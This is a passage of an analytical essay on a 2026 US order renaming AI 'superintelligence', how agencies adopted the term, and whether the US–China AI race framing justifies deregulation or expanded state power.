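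Trump had given simpler reasons at the United Nations a week before. He said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that the new name "sounds much better" (quoted in RedState's *Trump*, 2026). Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, interprets the change as a response to the public backlash against AI and data centres. The order doesn't mention that motive, but Trump's remark about how the name sounds makes it plausible.

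The order applies the name "superintelligence" to everything the law already called AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. That includes spam filters. Reporter.gr points out that academics have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that don't exist. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress could enact one.

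Critics quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* say that the name "super intelligence" exaggerates what AI can do now, or is "just marketing". The name could make people more hopeful about AI or more frightened of it. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence", but the poll didn't measure how the name affects people's beliefs about AI. A pollster could measure that by asking a random half of respondents how worried they are about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence".

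The term's double meaning may matter more than its flattering sound. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, used the official term in a November story, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and told readers that SI is commonly known as AI. Under a heading about "SI leaders", the story described an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of losing control to machines "1000x smarter" than people in every field. It then quoted Trump calling the technology "almost completely good". Wang was writing about a future machine and Trump was praising AI in general, but readers could easily think they disagreed about the same thing.

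The story also quoted Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wanted to "ban artificial superintelligence". Someone who had learned the government's meaning of "superintelligence" might think she wanted to ban ChatGPT.

### Who adopted the term

On the day of the UN speech, a State Department official told staff who deal with international organisations to change every reference to AI in their documents to "super intelligence", according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’*. By 20 October a cable had extended the rule to all the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026). The Navy told its personnel not to use the old term in any official capacity, even in wargame documents (*U.S. Navy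 Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026)). On 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo but the same programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

By early December agencies were mostly complying, though not consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduced a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Trump had called people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, so officials had good reason to use his term whatever they thought of it. Elon Musk also corrected himself after saying "AI" at the White House, and some companies told Lawler they would use "SI" mainly with the president and the federal government. This behavior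 resembles the reputational half of an availability cascade.

Others refused. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near real superintelligence.

Trump told reporters that China's president, Xi Jinping, "loves" the name "superintelligence" for AI (Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’*). Xi had not said so in public, and his interpreters kept using the old term. China's foreign ministry wrote only that it took note of the American position and respected the wording. Știrile ProTV's *China „respectă” decizia SUA de a redenumi inteligența artificială* introduced this polite reply to Romanian readers as evidence that China was considering using the new name itself.

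### What the race with China is supposed to be

Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", that America was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he rejected any "globalist scheme" of control. He also called warnings about AI a hoax, according to iDNES.cz's *Trump při projevu v OSN řekl, že po amerických volbách Írán chtít*. He argued that the same people had made predictions about global warming, according to Correio Braziliense's *Trump quer chamar inteligência artificial de 'superinteligência'* (2026). This argument is an attack on the people giving the warnings and contains no evidence about AI.

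The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats (Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026)). His list is not evidence that they are, and he stretches the word "existential" by including inequality, which hardly anyone expects to end humanity.

American officials had talked of an AI race well before September. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and an order that November, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), said America was "in a race for global technology dominance". The idea of a race combines several claims, including that China wants to lead the world in AI and that the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage. Officials often add that regulation would make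 America lose its lead.

There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Its government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Chinese companies make strong models, and the founder of one such company, DeepSeek, has said that its goal is general human-level AI. An analyst told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster in war.

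None of this shows that there is a finish line, because influence is a matter of degree and a country can gain or lose it every year. China's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", focused on getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services, which is more like the spread of electricity than a race to superintelligence. A secret state project could also exist, but officials who claim that one does should have to produce evidence.

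Officials are also unclear about how close the contest is. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same interview he said that China was probably many years behind in chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both statements may be true, because a country with worse chips can still make a harmful model. But the argument for hurrying applies whether a country is ahead or behind, so no fact about China's progress could count against it.

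The claim about regulation has the least support. The White House's June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes America's lead to its talented industry and its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The effects of those causes are hard to separate from the effects of money and better chips. China requires many chatbots to pass through a security assessment before public release, and Chinese companies are still America's strongest competitors. Bessent regards restrictions on chip exports, which are also government rules, as a way to protect the lead.

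### What the race has been used to justify

Officials have used the AI race mainly to oppose domestic regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of President Biden's AI policies and a search for other "onerous regulations" to remove, both meant to keep America dominant. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order described a race with adversaries for supremacy. The argument failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, even though supporters of the ban had said that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

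Both sides of the dispute over chip sales to China appeal to the AI race. People who want tighter limits say that advanced chips would help China catch up. Nvidia and its allies reply that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Appealing to the race therefore can't settle the policy, though it can make whoever loses the argument look unpatriotic. Marketing agencies have offered influencers money to spread the warning about China, and company leaders repeat it too. Amodei, who wanted to slow development, said at the signing of the accord, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and added that the country could win safely (Mint's *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*).

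China's government talks about cooperating on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November that they should prevent AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control. China's state media can be much harsher. Global Times had called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, and because it belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, its attack is best read as a message from the Chinese state. The friendlier language also serves China's interests, because China is short of advanced chips and gains from any agreement that loosens the limits on them.

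Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this. If he was right, the two governments can agree on a limit while still competing. Bessent made the same point when he insisted that the deal had nothing to do with the competition.

Many governments avoid describing AI as a race. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026) says that the risks are "inherently global" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. This is also a framing, which emphasises common interests and says little about what to do if a powerful country won't cooperate.

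### Whether this is another missile gap

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, have compared talk of an AI race with the imaginary missile gap of around 1960. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they argued that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it breeds mistrust and makes cooperation harder. They said it can also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety to save time, and that winning might give a small group enormous power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was in an all-out race to superintelligence, and that Americans could provoke such a race by acting as if China were already in one. He used to run Cambridge's existential risk centre, so he belongs to the movement for slower, more cooperative AI development.

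The comparison with the missile gap is strongest on the danger of assuming the worst about a rival's secret plans. It is weaker in other respects, since Kennedy said that America was behind, whereas Trump says it is far ahead. Soviet missiles could also be counted, so satellite photographs could settle the argument. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, and the results show that the competition is real, but China's intentions are much harder to verify. Better evidence of those intentions would include how much computing power the Chinese state gives to its most advanced projects, and what it has told the people running them to build.

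Other writers think the race is real and urgent. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of even months could matter. He also thought a comfortable lead would make everyone safer, because the leader would have time to stop and fix problems. For example, America could spend six extra months making a system safe and still finish first if it were a year ahead, but not if it were only three months ahead.

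This is a serious argument for export controls and for protecting laboratories from spies. It also implies that a country with a big lead should be willing to slow down and give up some of it for safety. Trump says the lead is big and refuses to slow down, so he is not using it for safety as Aschenbrenner intended. The disagreement with Ó hÉigeartaigh depends largely on whether superintelligence would bring a sudden and permanent advantage, and nobody has empirical evidence about that.

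### Fear of AI as a reason for state power

Fear of AI could also be used to justify giving governments too much power. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that if some future invention let a few people destroy civilisation, preventing it might require watching everyone almost all the time. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. He used the tag to explore what such a danger would imply, not to campaign for it, and he acknowledged that such surveillance could make tyranny easier.

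Real proposals are much narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments monitor large collections of AI chips, which cost far more than a household could afford. But the agreement would also restrict some research, and enforcing that would mean monitoring what researchers do as well as where chips are.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think this concentrates power and leaves society more fragile, and would rather strengthen defences against misuse. One reply is that doing nothing can also concentrate power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people who control very capable AI might seize a country without needing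 the soldiers and officials whom past dictators had to persuade. They think a company's executives could do this, as well as a president.

Trump's words and actions so far fit these predictions only in part, since it would be hard for him to demand emergency powers against a danger he calls a hoax. But he has claimed a good deal of personal authority over AI. A week before the UN speech, he said that he was a sufficient safeguard against it, iDNES.cz reported. In the speech, he said he had already used the Justice Department on the subject "very powerfully", but didn't explain how. He has also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

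The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, likes the accord but complains that it doesn't say when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. People who fear AI have reason to share that complaint. A voluntary accord lets companies and the president decide what it means, while a law that named the danger, required published evidence and expired unless Congress renewed it would restrain both.
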